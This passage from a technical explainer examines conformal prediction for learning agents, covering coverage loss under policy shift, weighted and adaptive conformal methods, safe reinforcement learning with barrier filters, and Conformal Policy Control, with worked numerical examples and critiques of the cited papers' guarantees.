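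As with Kuleshov's recalibration, this coverage is an average over inputs, but it holds for any n, not only as n goes to infinity. It is also an average over calibration sets, so coverage can be lower for a particular set. With 19 calibration points and a target of 95%, q is the largest of the 19 errors, and the chance that it covers less than 90% of new outcomes is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. With fewer than 19 points, a 95% interval is infinite.

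### How a new policy breaks the guarantee

Suppose the car's prediction errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 cm at low speed and 4 cm at high speed. The current policy drives slowly 90% of the time. With plenty of calibration data, the 95% interval is ±2.9 cm, which covers 99.6% of outcomes at low speed and 53% at high speed. The agent then switches to a policy that drives fast 90% of the time. Coverage falls to

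0.1 × 99.6% + 0.9 × 53% ≈ 58%,

although neither the network nor the environment has changed.

As with recalibration, the agent has no data from the new policy until it runs that policy. The interval also influences which policy the agent picks. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. In the paper's example, a car stays outside a circle around each predicted position of a pedestrian. A smaller circle lets the car pass closer, so the pedestrian reacts more strongly and the prediction errors grow larger than those in the calibration data.

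*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent's choice of policy voids the guarantee, even when the intervals would be valid for any policy fixed in advance, because the agent tends to choose policies whose risk it has underestimated.

Exchangeability usually fails within an episode too, because each state depends on the one before. A common solution is to calibrate on one number per episode, such as the largest error at any step. 95% coverage then requires at least 19 calibration episodes.

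### Weighting by a known shift

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) corrects for a change in inputs by weighting each calibration error by a likelihood ratio, which is the input's probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. In the car example, errors at high speed get a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9 and errors at low speed get a weight of 1/9. Using the weighted 95% quantile, 7.7 cm, restores 95% coverage under the new policy.

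Weighting the calibration points reduces the effective sample size. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a common rule of thumb for estimating this size, which divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. If 100 of 1,000 calibration points come from fast driving, but the agent will drive fast 90% of the time, the effective sample size is about 123, so coverage varies more from one calibration set to the next. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) runs the method at a stricter level to obtain a guarantee for the calibration set in hand.

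The theorem also assumes that outcomes depend on inputs in the same way as before, and that the old distribution covers every input the new one can produce. *KMM-CP* (2026) states this second assumption explicitly. If the new policy enters a room that the old one never visited, no weight can make up for the missing data.

For a learning agent, the hardest requirement to meet is knowing the ratio. The agent can compute how likely each policy is to choose each action, but the states that follow depend on the unknown dynamics f. Over a complete episode, f cancels because the same transition probabilities appear under both policies, so the ratio is the product of the action ratios at every step. This product can become very large. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely to take each of 100 actions, the ratio is about 13,800, and a few episodes receive nearly all the weight.

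### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop all assumptions about the data and adjust the interval after every outcome. Their method replaces α with a working level αₜ and updates it by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it did not, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers αₜ and widens the next interval, and a hit narrows it slightly. When αₜ falls below 0, the interval becomes infinite and cannot miss.

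Their experiments used α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. With these settings and a starting value of α₁ = 0.1, they prove that after T steps the share of misses differs from 10% by at most 181/T, whatever the data. Because αₜ never falls below −γ, the same argument gives a tighter limit on excess misses, with at most 0.1T + 21 misses in total.

These misses can come in a row. Each one lowers αₜ by 0.0045, so in the worst case the first 23 intervals all miss before one becomes infinite. A period without misses allows a longer run of them later. After 800 steps without a miss, αₜ has risen to 0.5. If a new policy then makes the errors jump, up to 112 intervals in a row can miss, yet the miss rate over all 912 steps is only 12%.

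The guarantee doesn't require the intervals to be useful. A method that reports an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time has 90% coverage in the long run. Gibbs and Candès's method did much better on real data. When they used it to predict the volatility of 12 stocks, coverage over two-year windows stayed near 90%, including for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed level failed to maintain coverage.

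The follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), adapts the step size and bounds the error over shorter periods. This error bound gives a bound on coverage only if coverage changes smoothly with the working level. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes that, for a fixed and bounded measure of error, suitably shrinking steps also find the correct quantile if the data are independent draws from one distribution. A changing policy does not produce such data.

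### Safe reinforcement learning with adaptive intervals

*Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Zhang and Luo, 2025) uses the adaptive method to keep a robot safe while it learns. The robot knows part of its dynamics and learns the rest as a weighted sum of 200 fixed features that approximate a Gaussian process. It starts with a small set of safe data. In each episode, it draws one set of weights by Thompson sampling, and a planner proposes actions based on the resulting model.

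A safety filter then changes each action as little as possible, using a barrier function h that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In the mobile-robot experiment, h at the next state had to be at least half its current value. If h is 0.40 now and the model predicts 0.27 after the action, the prediction exceeds the required 0.20 by 0.07. The filter allows the action only if this margin is at least the conformal quantile of past errors, so the action would pass with a quantile of 0.05 but not with 0.10.

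Their safety theorem states that any action passing the filter meets the barrier condition with probability at least 1 − α. The proof relies on adaptive conformal prediction for this coverage at a single step, but that method guarantees coverage only as a long-run average. Ordinary conformal prediction would guarantee single-step coverage if the data were exchangeable. The learning process does not satisfy this assumption, which the theorem therefore needs, because the filter uses the quantile to choose the action and the agent keeps changing its model.

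Even if the theorem held, α = 0.05 would permit many failures. If errors were independent, the chance that all 300 steps of an episode meet the condition would be about 2 × 10⁻⁷. A failed step does not necessarily mean a collision, because the condition is stricter than h ≥ 0.

They also state a regret bound of order √(P(P + n + K)K³T), up to logarithmic factors, for P features, n state coordinates and T episodes of K steps. For 50 episodes of the mobile robot, this is about 12 million, ignoring constants, or about 780 units of cost per step. The bound relies on the linear model and would not apply to a neural network.

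The experiments went much better than these numbers suggest. One task was to steer a mobile robot around an obstacle of radius 0.6, and the other was to hold a pendulum upright with a model whose mass and length were 20% too large. Each combination of task and model had ten learning runs of 50 episodes. The table shows the lowest value of h during training, averaged over the runs:

| Model of the unknown dynamics | Mobile robot | Pendulum |
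|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.021 | 0.34 |
| Random features | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| The paper's features | 0.009 | 0.009 |

All values are positive, so the agent stayed safe with each model. Without the conformal margin, the same barrier filter let the robot hit the obstacle. In the safe runs, the robot came close to the obstacle, passing 0.0075 from its edge at h = 0.009. With no failures in ten runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability per run is 26%. Zhou, Zhang and Luo conclude that the method works regardless of the model, but all three models were Gaussian processes or approximations of them, not neural networks.

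### Margins for a bounded policy change

*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) objects that adaptive methods react only after errors have occurred, which is too late when a policy changes abruptly. The agent can instead widen the interval in advance. If the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is at most δ, it uses the quantile at level 1 − α + δ.

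Suppose the robot car raises its share of fast driving from 10% to 13%, so δ = 0.03. The agent uses the 98% quantile, and the interval grows from ±2.9 to ±5.1 cm, although ±3.5 cm would have been enough. If δ exceeds 0.05, no finite interval is guaranteed to have 95% coverage.

Wang and colleagues divide the inputs into regions and calibrate each one separately, so they don't need to know how the policy shifts the states. They assume that the error distribution changes by at most a known amount per unit of distance, so the shift inside a small region is small under any policy. If that amount is 1 and α is 0.05, a region's diameter must be below 0.05. Covering a unit square then takes 841 square cells, but covering a seven-dimensional unit cube takes more than a trillion, and each cell needs its own data. In simulated traffic with several pedestrians, the method reached success rates above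 99.5%.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead bound how far the pedestrian's path can move when the car's controls change. The next policy's safety radius is

q + c × (largest change in the controls),

where q is the conformal quantile under the current policy and c follows from limits on how strongly the car and the pedestrian respond. The new policy depends on the radius and the radius on the new policy, so they solve for both together. If a change in the radius moves the pedestrian's path by at most κ times as much, and q is below the current radius r, the new radius is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). In a test with quadcopters, r was 8 m, q about 1.31 m and κ 0.6, which gives 3.82 m.

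The theorem covers each new policy before the agent runs it. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the policy is safe in at least a fraction 1 − α of its episodes, where δ now bounds the chance of an unlucky calibration set. The proof requires correct limits on the pedestrian's response and an initial radius already known to be safe. A pedestrian who stops or runs depending on a tiny change in the car's speed would violate those limits.

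In the car and pedestrian simulation, α was 0.1, δ was 0.05, and each policy ran 1,000 times. The radius settled near 0.78 and coverage stayed at the 90% target. When the agent recalibrated after each policy change but left out the margin, coverage dropped to almost zero in the early episodes and recovered only after the radius stopped changing. Coverage was also almost zero when the agent kept the margin but calibrated only once. In the quadcopter test, every method stayed safe, probably because the other aircraft had learned to avoid collisions themselves.

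A 90% guarantee still allows 100 unsafe runs out of 1,000 for each policy. The calibration risks also add up, so with δ = 0.05, the bound on the chance that at least one calibration fails reaches 100% after 20 policies unless the designer reduces δ over time. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the same kind of margin to controllers with barrier functions. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends it to teams of robots whose errors depend on one another.

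### Conformal Policy Control

Prinster and colleagues limit how far a new policy can depart from a trusted one, so they don't need to bound the environment's response. In each round, the agent sees a context, such as a question or a molecule to improve, and chooses an action. Each action has a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the proposed molecule is impossible to make. The agent has a safe policy whose expected loss is at most α, and an optimized policy of unknown risk.

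The method combines the two policies with a cap k. It gives each action the smaller of its probability under the optimized policy and k times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A very small k gives the safe policy, and a very large k gives the optimized policy.

To choose k, the agent estimates the risk of each combined policy from old data, weighted by likelihood ratios. It adds one imaginary data point with the largest possible loss and the largest possible weight, to account for the action it has not yet taken. Suppose the safe policy has taken action A 70 times with no violations, B 20 times with two violations, and C 10 times with five. The optimized policy would choose A 10% of the time, B 20% and C 70%.

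| Cap k | A | B | C | Cautious risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/7 (safe policy) | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.195 |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.27 |
| 7 (optimized policy) | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.41 |

At k = 1, actions B and C are 2.5 times as likely as under the safe policy, so their seven violations count as 17.5. The imaginary point adds 2.5, for a total of 20. Dividing by the total weight of 102.5 gives 0.195, which is below α = 0.2, so the agent uses k = 1.

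The agent tests the caps from smallest to largest and stops at the first one that fails. This prevents it from picking a much more aggressive policy whose estimate happens to fall below α by luck. The theorem bounds the expected loss in each round by

α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε,

where ε is the average relative change in the cap when one calibration point is replaced by another. In the example, one more violation by C would raise the estimate at k = 1 to 0.22, and the cap would drop to 0.5, a relative change of 100%. If 5% of replacements had this effect and the rest had none, ε would be 0.05 and the bound 0.24.

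The method does not require uncertainty estimates from a neural network, and the agent can compute every likelihood ratio from its own policies. But computing the exact weights requires summing over all orderings of the past data, and 20 data points have about 2 × 10¹⁸ orderings. In practice, Prinster and colleagues treat past data as draws from a mixture of the earlier policies and estimate the largest weight from samples, but the theorem does not cover these approximations.

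The contexts must also keep the same distribution when the policy changes. This is reasonable for users' questions, but not for a robot, whose next state depends on its last action. Treating an entire episode as one action would solve this problem, but it would produce the enormous products of ratios that also arise in weighted conformal prediction.

Prinster and colleagues tested policy control on three kinds of problem:

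- In active learning, the agent chose which records to label from three datasets, and some records were off limits. The violation rate stayed at the target of 0.2, and the prediction error was sometimes lower than without control.
- In sequence design, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed strings of 32 symbols. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. Control kept this share near the chosen limit, and with α above 0.6 the agent found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer trials.
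- In a two-dimensional search with an unknown constraint, violations stayed well below the target of 0.4. The standard method exceeded 0.4 at all three settings, with similar or lower reward.

These limits suit a computer that proposes molecules, where a violation wastes one trial. They are far too loose for a car.

### Average coverage and a limit in every episode

Conformal methods allow a steady share of failures, whereas a pessimistic proof covers the whole run at once. Over 1,000 episodes with one interval each and α = 0.1, a guarantee for each episode permits 100 misses on average. The adaptive method permits up to 121, which may include all of the first 23 episodes. Accurate intervals later bring the average back to 10%, but they do not undo an earlier breach of a limit that applies to every episode.

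A designer could ask for a 95% chance that all 1,000 intervals hold by setting α = 0.05/1,000 for each. Every new policy would then need at least 19,999 calibration episodes, or a reliable margin for the change from the previous policy.

A fixed α is also too weak for an optimistic agent. If the intervals may fail in 5% of episodes and each failure can lose a fixed amount of reward, the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Letting α shrink to zero would require ever larger calibration sets. A more fundamental problem is that the proof requires coverage along the best policy's path, and if the agent has never followed that path, there are no held-out errors from it.

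Conformal Policy Control comes closest to the pessimistic guarantee because it bounds the expected loss in every round. But that expectation also averages over calibration sets. If half of the calibration sets led to a policy with a risk of 0.1 and the other half to one with a risk of 0.3, the average would meet a limit of 0.2, but the agent would have a 50% chance of running a policy that exceeds that limit.
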